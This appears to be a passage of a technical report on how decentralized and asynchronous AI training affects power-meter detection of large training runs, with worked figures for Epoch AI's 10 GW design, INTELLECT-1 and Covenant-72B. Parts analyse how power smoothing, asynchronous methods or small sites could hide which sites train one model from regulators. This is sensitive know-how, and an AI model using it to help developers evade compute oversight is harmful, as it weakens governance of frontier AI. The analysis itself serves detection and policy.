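The 8.5 MW figure is an average (strictly, the root mean square) over many possible arrangements. The swing of eight unaligned workers is above 12 MW about 13% of the time and below 3 MW about 12% of the time, so a short recording could show a strong rhythm or almost none.

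How much the swing shrinks depends on the number of workers. The next table shows the same 80 MW run split among different numbers of workers, with each worker still assumed to swing by 30% of its own load.

| Workers | Load of each | Swing if aligned | Typical swing if unaligned | Unaligned swing as share of total load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 MW | 24 MW | 24 MW | 30% |
| 2 | 40 MW | 24 MW | 17 MW | 21% |
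| 4 | 20 MW | 24 MW | 12 MW | 15% |
| 8 | 10 MW | 24 MW | 8.5 MW | 11% |
| 16 | 5 MW | 24 MW | 6 MW | 7.5% |
| 64 | 1.25 MW | 24 MW | 3 MW | 3.8% |

A developer would need 100 workers to cut the swing to a tenth. Model quality already seems to decline at 16, so the realistic reduction today is roughly a factor of three or four.

The workers' power swings cancel only where their power flows through the same meter. A meter on a single worker would still record the full swing of 3 MW on 10 MW, because that worker's own chips remain in lockstep. If each of the eight workers had its own building, every building's meter would show a 30% swing, whether or not the workers were aligned.

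The shared pauses of ordinary DiLoCo also disappear, because the workers never all stop for an exchange.

### When the phases aren't random

Workers that start together are aligned at first. If each step's length varies independently by 1%, the formula in the section on DiLoCo puts the aligned part of the swing at 14% of its original size after 1,000 steps and 2% after 2,000. At two seconds per step, 2,000 steps take a little over an hour. The exchanges in Decoupled DiLoCo don't realign the workers, but restarting the whole run would.

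Workers drift out of alignment sooner when the differences in their speed last. Kimpson and colleagues cite evidence that overheating chips, congested links and similar faults can slow a run by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. In a synchronous run, such a fault slows all the workers together, so they stay aligned, but in an asynchronous run it slows only the affected worker.

But small, steady differences in speed make the workers' phases shift regularly instead of randomly. If one worker takes a step every 2.00 seconds and another every 2.02, they move in and out of alignment every 3.4 minutes, and their combined power swing grows and shrinks over the same period. A meter that recorded for long enough could separate the two frequencies. The difference would be much larger with Google's two generations of chip. An 18% difference in speed would turn a two-second step into one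 of about 2.4 seconds, and the total power draw would contain two distinct rhythms, one for each kind of chip.

The √N rule also assumes workers of similar size. When they differ, the typical swing is the square root of the sum of the squared swings:

A_typical = √(a_1² + a_2² + … + a_N²)

One worker with a power swing of 17 MW and seven with swings of 1 MW each would produce a combined swing of 24 MW if their swings were aligned and about 17.2 MW if they were not. A developer who added a few small sites to one big cluster would leave the big cluster's power swings almost unchanged.

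Any waiting between workers restores some alignment. If Decoupled DiLoCo required a quorum of all eight workers, they would run close to lockstep, because a fragment is due at every step. In a gossip method, two workers that have just exchanged results may start the next round together. If all eight workers paired off at about the same time, they would act like four workers with a swing of 6 MW each, and the typical combined swing would be 6 × √4 = 12 MW. It would then fall towards 8.5 MW as the partners drifted apart. NoLoCo's changing routes between machines align the workers more closely, because a machine can't begin its part of a step until another has passed on its results.

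Events outside the algorithm can have the same effect. A voltage dip or cooling failure could stop every worker in a building, and they might restart together. Decoupled DiLoCo also has all its workers save checkpoints at the same point in the run, as counted by the synchronizer. Google designed training to continue during the save, but if saving slowed the chips, their power draw would dip at nearly the same time.

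### Failures, new workers and the slow trend

Asynchronous training also changes the slower features of the power trace. At the simulated failure rate, a synchronous run on 150,000 chips would stop every 3.5 minutes, and its whole load would drop for tens of seconds each time. With eight asynchronous workers, the same failure would interrupt only one of them, so the drop would be an eighth as large, or at most 10 MW in the 80 MW example. Someone who relied on sudden, site-wide falls in power to identify training would see far fewer of them.

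Adding and removing workers has the opposite effect on the daily record. The load of a conventional run is fairly constant for weeks, apart from interruptions. A run that grows from four 10 MW workers to eight every night would alternate between 40 and 80 MW. Google's most extreme test used up to 16 workers, which at 10 MW each would take the load from 40 to 160 MW. Each added worker would raise the load by 10 MW for hours, long enough for even fifteen-minute readings to record.

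Whether the building meter shows these steps depends on what the chips were doing before. Suppose a site uses 60 MW to answer users' questions by day and 20 MW by night, and four training workers use the spare 40 MW each night. The site then draws a constant 60 MW, so its hourly record looks like that of an uninterrupted training run, although it trains only at night. During the night, a fast meter would record a typical swing of 6 MW from the four unaligned workers. In the morning, that swing would disappear, but the average would stay the same.

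Total energy changes much less than either of these patterns. In the scavenging tests, the extra workers shortened the run but left the computation unchanged, so with chips of the same type, the run would use about the same energy in less time. Older chips can raise the total because they generally need more energy per operation, while less time spent waiting lowers it slightly.

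## One training run across several large data centres

Google's asynchronous run across four American regions trained a fairly small model. Google has combined data centres to train its largest models since 2023, and in the runs it has described, every chip waited for the exchange at the end of each step. A developer can therefore split a run between sites without a low-communication method, but using one greatly affects what the sites' power traces have in common.

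### Why developers split a run

The main reason to spread a training run across several data centres is the difficulty of getting enough electricity at one site. In the United States, requests to connect a load of more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an October 2025 study by the research institute Epoch AI. Utilities also hesitate to build power lines for one huge customer that might go bankrupt, and even the country's strongest lines carry only 6 to 7 GW (1 GW is 1,000 MW) over long distances. Some developers generate their own power while they wait for a connection, but Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre that would generate more than 1 GW of its own power.

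Microsoft gives a similar reason for putting its second Fairwater data centre in Atlanta, far from the first in Wisconsin. According to its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the availability of land and power made it necessary to spread the work. Splitting a training run can also save construction time, because a developer can build smaller sites where power plants have spare capacity, start training at the first sites finished and link the others later.

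Splitting a run across sites limits the damage from failures only if the sites don't have to wait for each other. In a synchronous run, a fault at one site stops them all, and each long-distance link can also fail. Hardware failures interrupted the training of Gemini 2.5 several times an hour, according to Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), but elastic software cut each delay from ten minutes or more to tens of seconds. The run then continued at about 97% of full speed until the failed chips recovered. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports a goodput of 93% for the run, compared with 97% for the smaller first Gemini run.

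### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

Epoch AI worked out what it would take to train one model with 10 GW spread over much of the eastern United States. Its design uses 23 gas-fired power plants between Illinois and Georgia, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of rarely used capacity. A data centre near each plant would use part of the 10 GW, and about 4,800 km of optical fibre would connect the sites in a ring. The sites could hold about 51,000 NVIDIA GB200 racks, or 3.7 million chips. In 100 days, these chips could perform 5 × 10^28 operations, 500 times California's threshold and about 100 times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest run known at the time.

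The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, with 4 trillion active per token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Each site processes a share of the batch in proportion to its number of chips, and all 23 sites exchange gradients after every step, as in ordinary synchronous training.

Each step takes about 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI wanted the exchange to add no more than 5%, or about a quarter of a second. The time it takes is roughly

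X = ℓ/v + b·N/B

Here ℓ is the length of the ring, v is the speed of light in the fibre, N is the number of parameters, b is the number of bits sent for each parameter, and B is the bandwidth. Light takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so 4,800 km adds a delay of 24 milliseconds. Sending 16 bits for each of 72 trillion parameters at 6 petabits per second (Pbit/s; a petabit is a million gigabits) takes another 192 milliseconds. The total is about 0.22 seconds, just within the limit.

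Spending more can shorten the second term but hardly the first. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million to lay the fibre and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres, and the racks would cost another $150 billion. Even at ten times the price, the network would be a small part of the total.

The assumption about step length matters more than the price of fibre. A larger batch makes each step longer and exchanges rarer, but beyond a certain size extra tokens barely improve the gradient. Bergsma and colleagues found that this limit grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data, and Epoch AI extrapolated their results to put it at 1.1 billion tokens. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*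 (Epoch AI, 2025) gives its training data as 14.8 trillion tokens, so scaling its batch by the same rule gives about 730 million tokens. Steps would then last 3.2 seconds, and the exchange would add 7% to that time.

If useful batches stopped growing at 63 million tokens, however, a step would last only 0.27 seconds. The exchange would add about 80% to that time, and the fibre delay alone would add 9% at any bandwidth. Distance is harmless in Epoch AI's design because very large runs can have long steps. The calculation is pessimistic, though, because it assumes that no part of the exchange overlaps with computing.

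Epoch AI also doubts that these particular plants would sell so much of their capacity. The data centres would also have to cut their use when the grid needed the power. Epoch AI concludes that the design is technically feasible but that companies would prefer one large campus, mainly because it is simpler to run and allows more training methods. It expects single sites of up to about 1 GW and, for more than 10 GW, a network of sites that each draw a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

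### What companies have trained, and what they have announced

Google has the longest public record of multi-site training. According to its report *Gemini* (2023), the company trained Gemini Ultra, the largest first-generation Gemini model, on TPUs in multiple data centres. Each pod, a cluster of thousands of tightly linked chips, held its own copy of the model, and the pods trained synchronously. Google also trained Gemini 2.5 synchronously, on several pods of 8,960 chips in multiple data centres.

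Google hasn't published how far apart these data centres were. Epoch AI suspects that those for Gemini 2.5 were two to four neighbouring buildings with a combined draw of 20 to 200 MW. But in Patel's February 2025 interview, *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer*, Dean, Google's chief scientist, said that the company's largest runs covered several metropolitan areas "fully synchronously". He said a delay of 50 milliseconds hardly mattered because a training step for a large model takes a few seconds. Shazeer added that bandwidth was the real constraint.

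OpenAI also used several data centres for GPT-4.5, but Kryś and colleagues note that the distances between them aren't public. Epoch AI mentions a test in which NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. No developer seems to have documented a more recent multi-site run of a leading model in as much detail as Google did for Gemini 2.5. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for example, describes distributing training over multiple TPU devices, which could be at one site or several.

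Announcements of capacity are much more ambitious. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft says the network supports one training job at several sites, with all the chips updating the model at the same time, but it names no model trained this way. Mark Russinovich, a senior engineer at the company, said that Microsoft needs to be able to train across regions and that others hadn't run into this problem because they hadn't reached its scale. However, Dean had already described Google's runs across metropolitan areas. The link isn't evidence of a joint run, because the network also lets Microsoft move many other kinds of AI work between sites, according to the company's *Infinite scale* (2025).

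Meta is building Prometheus, a cluster that will have 1 GW of capacity across several buildings in one region, according to its *Building Prometheus* (2026). The network can carry 16 to 48 Pbit/s between a pair of regions, as Techstrong IT reports, or about three to eight times what Epoch AI's design needs. Meta was thus planning for bandwidth that Epoch AI had called "mind-boggling" only months earlier, in 2025, though perhaps over shorter distances. Google Cloud advertises a network that can join 134,000 of its TPU 8t chips in one data centre and more than a million across several sites. These figures are what the networks can support and don't show that anyone has trained a model on that many chips.

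### Comparing the traces of synchronous sites

Suppose Microsoft trained one model in lockstep at its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites, with steps of two seconds. A signal takes about 5.6 milliseconds to travel through 700 miles of fibre. Even if the route is twice as long, the delay is under 1% of a step, so power at both sites would rise and fall almost simultaneously. Someone with a fast meter at each site and clocks that agree to within a tenth of a second could check this.

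A similar rhythm isn't enough to link two sites, because unrelated runs on the same hardware could both have steps of about two seconds. Counting the steps is a much better test. If two sites take steps of T_A and T_B seconds, the difference between their counts after t seconds is

D = t · (1/T_A − 1/T_B)

In a synchronous run, D stays at zero throughout. If the sites are not synchronized, and one takes 2.00 seconds per step and the other 2.01, they differ by one step after less than seven minutes and by about 215 after a day. Synchronous sites also slow down together. An overheating chip in Atlanta would slow the steps in Wisconsin by the same amount, and unsynchronized sites are very unlikely to match like this by chance.

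Interruptions could show that two sites share a training run, even if the power meters were too slow to count training steps. Suppose failures stop a run four times an hour for some tens of seconds, in line with Google's description of Gemini 2.5. If the sites share the run, all 96 stops in a day would occur at both sites at the same time. If they have separate runs that stop at random times, only about one stop a day at the first site would fall within five seconds of a stop at the second. A single shared stop would be weak evidence, because a grid disturbance can hit both sites at once.

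This is all inference from how synchronous training works. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of real power traces from two sites of one run, and operators' efforts to smooth their loads would make such a comparison harder. Microsoft, for example, has developed filler work, chip power limits and on-site storage with its partners, and these could hide the repeated power swings from training steps. The longer stops are harder to hide, but a large enough battery could cover some of them.

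Developers of a run as large as the one Epoch AI designed would have little choice but to smooth its power draw. The average site in that design draws 436 MW. If its power fell by 30% during each exchange, the drop would be about 130 MW for a fifth of a second. A meter that averages over one second would show a drop of at most 28 MW. But the 23 sites are all on the eastern grid, and their power would fall together, by a combined 3 GW every five seconds. The faulty Florida plant disturbed the grid as far away as New England with pulses of only 200 MW.

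### When the sites stop waiting for each other

With DiLoCo or asynchronous training, the sites' power signatures have less in common, but the shared features don't all disappear at once. The table assumes one worker per site and no smoothing.

| Feature of the sites' traces | Exchange at every step | Ordinary DiLoCo | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | Always equal | Equal at the end of each round | Different |
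| Timing within a step | Aligned | Aligned after each exchange, then drifts | Unrelated |
| Pause for the exchange | Shared, at every step | Shared, once per round | None |
| Failure at one site | All sites stop | The others stop at the end of the round | The others continue |

The synchronized pauses in ordinary DiLoCo could make the link between distant sites easier to notice. If several data centres in different states all pause for 20 seconds at the same moment every nine minutes, an observer can connect them without fast meters or a long recording. Overlapping the exchange with training removes this clue. In an asynchronous run like the one Google tested, little remains to link the sites except events that affect the whole run, such as its start, its end or a complete restart.

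The sites may also do different kinds of work. Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a 10 GW cluster would go to generating synthetic data and to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the scores. One site could generate the attempts while another updates the model. The first site's power trace would then resemble that of inference, even though its work contributes to training the same model.

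Asynchronous training also weakens a clue outside the power record, the construction of network links between sites. A synchronous run between distant sites needs dedicated fibre with very high capacity, and laying it involves permits and visible work. According to Douillard, in a simulation with eight data centres, Decoupled DiLoCo cut the required bandwidth from 198 to 0.84 Gbit/s, so existing lines could carry the traffic of a much larger run. Monitoring traffic might still reveal which sites exchange data, but Kryś and colleagues think this will be difficult unless cloud providers share information.

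### What remains visible

A data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts needs a grid connection or its own power plant, as well as permits, cooling equipment and a good deal of land, whatever training method it uses. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that some people worry decentralized training will make it harder for governments to know who has enough computing power to train the most advanced models, but this seems overstated for developers with large sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks such sites from satellite images and permits, and in September 2026 it covered 86 of them, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI hasn't catalogued the other 56%, but it may still be possible to find.

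Splitting a run between sites this large wouldn't bring any of them below the legal thresholds either. On Epoch AI's assumptions, about 20 MW of GB200 racks can perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold, in 100 days. The smallest of the 23 sites has 307 MW, enough to perform about 15 times as many operations by itself in the same time.

An observer may no longer be able to tell that the sites are working on one model. Suppose a regulator knew that all 23 sites had been training for 100 days but not which of them were working together. The largest run could be anything from 4 × 10^27 operations, if the biggest site trained its own model, to 5 × 10^28, if all the sites trained one together. Adding up the electricity bills wouldn't narrow this thirteenfold range. Comparing the sites' power traces might narrow it if they trained in lockstep and the operator hadn't smoothed their loads.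 If they trained asynchronously, the regulator would need network records or the developer's own account.

If a 10 GW training run were spread over a thousand sites, each would draw 10 MW, about half the power a site needs to reach California's threshold in 100 days. Epoch AI considered a network of this kind and saw little advantage in such small data centres, except perhaps for concealing them.

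## Training over the internet with volunteered or pooled machines

In the best-known decentralized runs, companies and individuals supply servers and connect them over the public internet. A typical contribution is a single server with eight chips, and a 10 MW site is more than a thousand times larger. Covenant-72B, the largest of these runs with a detailed public record, combined up to 20 contributors at a time and used roughly a thousandth of the computation of a leading commercial model.

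### What changes when many parties own the machines

Slow connections cause the most trouble. Epoch AI gives 60 Mbit/s as a typical home upload speed. At that speed, a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years to train if the machines exchanged full gradients at every step. Organisers therefore have to make the exchanges less frequent, smaller or both.

Owners can also withdraw their machines or lose their connection at any moment. Chips fail often in a company's data centre too, but the company has spares and decides when to restart. Contributed chips vary in speed and memory, and a consumer graphics card can't hold a large model.

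Organisers can't simply trust the updates that contributors send, a problem that a company training on its own chips hardly has. A contributor could send a useless update because of a fault, copy someone else's update to collect a reward, or try to damage the model. Organisers either admit only approved contributors or test the updates that strangers send. Epoch AI expects engineers to be able to handle mixed hardware and untrusted contributors, and considers bandwidth the more important technical problem.

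### SWARM and OpenDiLoCo

*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to train models too large for any single machine available. It builds on pipeline parallelism, in which each machine holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the machine holding the next layers. An ordinary pipeline is only as fast as its slowest machine, and it stops if any machine fails.

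In SWARM, several machines hold the same layers, and each small batch of data takes its own route through the machines. A machine that works twice as fast receives twice as many batches. If a machine disconnects, others with the same layers take over its work. Machines also regularly move to whichever part of the model has too few machines.

Larger models make this kind of splitting easier. Suppose a layer multiplies two n × n matrices and sends the result on. The multiplication takes time proportional to n³, but the result contains only n² numbers, so

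communication time / computing time ∝ n² / n³ = 1/n

Doubling n halves the ratio of communication to computation. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law. They used SWARM to train a language model with one billion parameters on fairly weak NVIDIA T4 chips with connections below 200 Mbit/s. The model reused the same parameters in several layers and would have had about 13 billion without this sharing. The chips were in cheap cloud machines that the provider could reclaim without warning.

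Prime Intellect's engineers started from DiLoCo instead, so each contributor held a full copy of the model and exchanged results rarely. Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024), in *OpenDiLoCo*, released an open version of the method and tested it on models with up to three times as many parameters as the original experiments. They trained one model across two continents and three countries, with the chips computing 90 to 95% of the time. The paper's abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives the number of countries as four and adds that DiLoCo isn't necessarily a substitute for synchronous training, because over a small number of steps it makes less progress with the same amount of computation.

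### INTELLECT-1

After this test, Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, as described in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024). Thirty approved contributors supplied servers, each with eight H100s. The run lasted 42 days in October and November 2024. It started with four servers and grew to as many as 14, in five countries on three continents.

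Each server trained alone for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then they all exchanged their changes to the model as 8-bit numbers. The connections carried between 500 Mbit/s and 4 Gbit/s, but a fast one could suddenly become slow for no apparent reason. Software kept measuring the speeds and rearranged the ring of servers to make its slowest link as fast as possible. Even so, some exchanges between continents took twice the median time.

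Every server sent a signal every two seconds, and the software dropped any server that sent none for six seconds. This worked well when one server was lost at a time. When four of 12 servers disappeared at once, training became unstable, and the team went back to a checkpoint.

The whole run also paused every few days to let new servers join. A new server had to download the current training state, which took 30 to 60 minutes. The other servers could have kept training during the download, but in tests the new server's first steps then produced small jumps in the loss, so Jaghouar and colleagues stopped the run instead.

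### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run by the company Covenant AI, with researchers from the Canadian institute Mila. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could take part without approval, and Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for contributing computing power, coordinated the work.

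"Suitable hardware" meant at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, well beyond a home computer. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with at most 20 contributing to each round and 16.9 on average.

#### How the compression works

Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo that *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduced. Each participant takes 30 inner steps and calculates its total change Δ_r, as in DiLoCo. It then adds what it left unsent in earlier rounds, e_r, and sends only the largest numbers:

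c_r = β · e_r + Δ_r

s_r = Q(Top-k(c_r))

e_r,new = c_r − s_r

Top-k keeps only the k largest numbers in each block, and Q rounds them to 2 bits. All participants then multiply the average of the s_r by an outer step size and subtract the result from the shared model.

The participant sends 64 of the 4,096 numbers in each block. Each number sent needs 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block (2¹² = 4,096). A block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, compared with 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits uncompressed, which is the 146-fold reduction Lidin and colleagues report. In theory, about 7.4 bits per position would be enough, but the more elaborate encoding slowed the system down too much.

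The leftovers are essential because a participant sends less than 2% of its numbers. Lidin and colleagues set β to 0.95. If a parameter needs the same small change in every round, its total grows towards 20 times that change while it goes unsent, so it is likely to be sent eventually. The leftovers also carry old changes forward, which has much of the same effect as DiLoCo's outer momentum, so SparseLoCo leaves the momentum out.

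#### Checking the work of strangers

A program called Gauntlet selected which participants' updates to use. It measured the model's loss on a small sample of data before and after applying an update, and also compared the improvement on the participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data. An update that helped more on the other data received a negative score, because the participant had probably copied it or skipped the assigned work.

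Gauntlet ran these tests on only some participants in each round and kept a running ranking of all of them. It also scaled every update relative to the median size so that no single participant could dominate the average. On average, 24.4 participants submitted work in each round, so replacements were available when someone dropped out.

This arrangement is open but partly centralised, because a validator selects the updates and participants exchange them through storage run by Cloudflare. The run therefore wasn't decentralised under Kryś and colleagues' strict definition. Covenant AI has since left Bittensor. Covenant AI's founder accused a Bittensor co-founder of trying to regain control over the project, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*.

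#### Time spent computing

Lidin and colleagues fixed the computing part of each round at 20 minutes. The exchange took another 70 seconds on average, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The INTELLECT-1 run, which trained a model one-seventh the size, reached about 83% when its servers were on three continents.

However, the 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the stated maximum speeds of 110 Mbit/s for uploads and 500 Mbit/s for downloads. After compression, one participant's update is still about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 Mbit/s takes 145 seconds, and downloading the updates of 19 others at 500 Mbit/s takes ten minutes. The intended unit may have been megabytes, since downloads at 500 megabytes a second would be eight times as fast and would roughly fit. If the speeds are correct as printed, the chips would have waited much longer, and the pauses in their power draw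 would have been far more noticeable.

#### How good the model is

The table compares Covenant-72B with two earlier models trained over the internet and two trained in ordinary data centres, K2 by the open research group LLM360 and Meta's Llama 2. The first row uses the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The scores are percentages from tests given without worked examples.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | Llama 2 70B |
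|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation (FLOP) | 6.0 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

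Covenant-72B is clearly the best of the internet-trained models and roughly level with the other two. Its lead on MMLU depends on a short final training phase with higher-quality data, about a quarter of it instructions, which raised its score from 62.5% to 67.1%. Llama 2, released in 2023, is also an old standard, as Import AI's *ImportAI 449* points out. The models differ in their data and training recipes, and nobody has trained the same model on the same data in a data centre, so it is unknown how much training over the internet lowers quality.

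After further training for conversation, Covenant-72B scored 63.9% on a test of school mathematics, against 79.0% for the K2 chat model. It did better than K2 on harder mathematics and on following instructions. These results show no sign of the general collapse that Acker and colleagues saw in their small DiLoCo model.

Its 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP is about 1/21 of the EU's threshold and less than 1/200 of California's. Epoch AI's 2025 figure for Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is roughly a thousand times higher, and the largest runs since then have probably used more.

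### Other recent runs

0G Labs, a blockchain company, disputes Covenant AI's record. In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained the largest decentralized model, with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025. That model came from the DiLoCoX experiment by Qi and colleagues, a short test over artificially slowed links, without the independent participants or full training run of Covenant-72B. 0G Labs announced in March 2026 that it had begun retraining the model in public.

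Nous Research, another start-up, admitted only approved contributors to its training run for Consilience 40B. Their machines exchanged compressed updates at every step instead of every few dozen steps. The version that Lidin and colleagues tested scored no better than guessing on MMLU. Nous Research and Prime Intellect don't appear to have trained a larger model over the internet in 2026. Prime Intellect's latest large model, INTELLECT-3, used a conventional cluster, according to Epoch AI.

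Prime Intellect's earlier *INTELLECT-2* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, and anyone could contribute. Contributors' machines generated attempts at problems while other machines updated the model. This suits slow connections because contributors can work with a version of the model a few steps out of date. Epoch AI counts more than 800 machines and estimates that the contributors used about four times as much computation as the machines doing the updates, so most of the hardware would have had the power draw of inference.

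Pluralis Research is closest to the original idea of pooling small machines. Like SWARM, its system divides the model's layers among the participants, so no participant needs a chip that can hold the whole model. Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics chips. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, its newer runs mix home computers with rented cloud machines.

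| Pluralis run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8.6 billion | 531.8 billion | 2.7 × 10²² |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ |

The newest run used little data because it was a test of the system. None of the three came near Covenant-72B. According to the public dashboard of the 8B run, Pluralis itself operated 92% of the computing power, so outside contributors supplied only 8%. The chips achieved 20.5% of their theoretical speed, about half of what the dashboard gives for a single server in a data centre. Some of the difference is probably time spent waiting for other machines, so chips in these systems can't be assumed to spend a high share of their time computing.

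### How far training over the internet could grow

In December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The largest conventional runs were growing fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up about five and a half years later.

Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to prevent much larger training runs over the internet. INTELLECT-1 reduced communication only by exchanging updates rarely and sending them as 8-bit numbers. Stronger compression could allow a model eight times larger over the same connections. Because a larger model is normally trained on proportionally more data, the run could use about 64 times as much computation. Continuing to train during the exchanges could allow another fourfold increase. These estimates assume that the techniques still work well together at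 a much larger scale.

The loss of quality grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI estimates from the results of Charles and colleagues that going from one worker to eight lowers quality as much as cutting computation by a factor of 1.5. If every eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 workers would need about six times as much computation as a conventional run to produce an equally good model.

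Epoch AI thinks the larger obstacle is finding enough machines. It compares AI training with two projects that attracted a lot of hardware. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, it would perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, twice the EU's threshold. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would buy a gigawatt of AI computing, enough for 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes from these cases that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold.

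The low end of that range agrees with Covenant-72B's own figures. With 20 participants, the run performed about 8 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second, and folding@home's peak was 30 times higher. Epoch AI also gives a throughput of 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second for Covenant AI's network, which seems about ten times too high. At that throughput, folding@home's peak would be only three times higher.

Growth has been slower than the long-term trend since late 2024. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 and came out about 16 months later, which implies growth of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's rate for conventional training is at least as fast, so the gap would stay the same at that rate. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but the later Pluralis runs don't suggest a return to 20-fold growth. Large companies have little reason to help, since they can build more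 efficient data centres of their own.

### The power draw of one contributor

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the power draw of a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. The server drew 1.86 kW when idle. While it trained a language model with about 13 billion parameters, its median draw was 7.92 kW and its maximum was 8.42 kW, well below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kW.

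INTELLECT-1 used servers of this type, so its power traces can be estimated by combining these measurements with the timing of the run. At the peak of 14 servers, the total would have been about 110 kW, spread over three continents. The average power of one server is

P_average = P_work · [1 − (1 − u) · d]

Here u is the share of time spent computing and d is the fraction by which power falls during the exchange. If a server's power falls to idle, d is 0.77. The next table uses the median exchange times that Jaghouar and colleagues reported. Its last column gives the largest drop in fifteen-minute average power.

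| Location of servers | Exchange | Time computing | Average power | Drop in 15-minute average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 s | 95.7% | 7.7 kW | 9% |
| United States and Europe | 382 s | 85.6% | 7.1 kW | 32% |
| Three continents | 469 s | 83.0% | 6.9 kW | 40% |

With the servers on three continents, even a slow power meter on one server would have recorded a deep dip about every 46 minutes. The real dips were probably shallower, because the servers' ordinary processors were compressing and averaging the updates during them.

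Covenant-72B's power trace should be much flatter because the run spent a high share of its time computing. If the power of its B200 servers fell by the same fraction during each pause, average power would be within about 4% of the level during computation, and the 70-second pause for the exchange would lower a fifteen-minute average by at most 6%. Readings taken once a minute at the server would still show every pause.

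The steps are slow, taking about 23 seconds each in INTELLECT-1 and about 40 in Covenant-72B. Kimpson and colleagues' method of looking for training at a building meter covers cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3 seconds, so it would miss them. Power may also fluctuate faster within each step if the server processes its batch in several parts, but only by a few kilowatts at most. Latif and colleagues took one reading a minute, which is too infrequent to show either the steps or the fluctuations within them.

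### What a building meter can separate

If a contributor's server were in one of Meta's 30 MW buildings, its 7.9 kW would be less than 0.03% of the load. A meter there would include the server's energy in the total, but the server couldn't be identified from the reading. Even at a small 1 MW data centre, the server would be 0.8% of the load, and a cooling unit switching on or off could easily cause a larger change.

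The same server would stand out in a house, where it would use about 190 kilowatt-hours a day, several times what a typical household uses. An electric car can draw as much power while charging, but only for a few hours, while the server would run for weeks. The meter would show a large, continuous load, but a cryptocurrency miner or a server answering users' questions could produce the same reading. A consumer graphics card of the kind many Pluralis participants used draws a few hundred watts, about as much as a small heater.

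An observer who knows when a training run paused can use the repeated pauses to find its small load among larger ones. The timing was fairly easy to learn for these runs, because INTELLECT-1 had a live public dashboard and Covenant-72B's participants uploaded their work to storage that all of them could read. The observer could line up the power readings from M rounds and average them, which would shrink random fluctuations of size σ to σ/√M without shrinking the drop in power during each pause.

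Suppose a server's power use falls by 6 kW at every exchange, while the rest of the building's power use varies randomly by 60 kW. Averaging the readings over 2,500 rounds would reduce that variation to 1.2 kW, and the 6 kW drop would stand out clearly. At Covenant-72B's pace of one round every 21 minutes, 2,500 rounds would take 37 days, and that run lasted at least 91 days, with 6,190 rounds. If the random variation were 600 kW, an observer would need ten years of readings to see the drop as clearly.

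## Whether the loss of rhythm defeats detection

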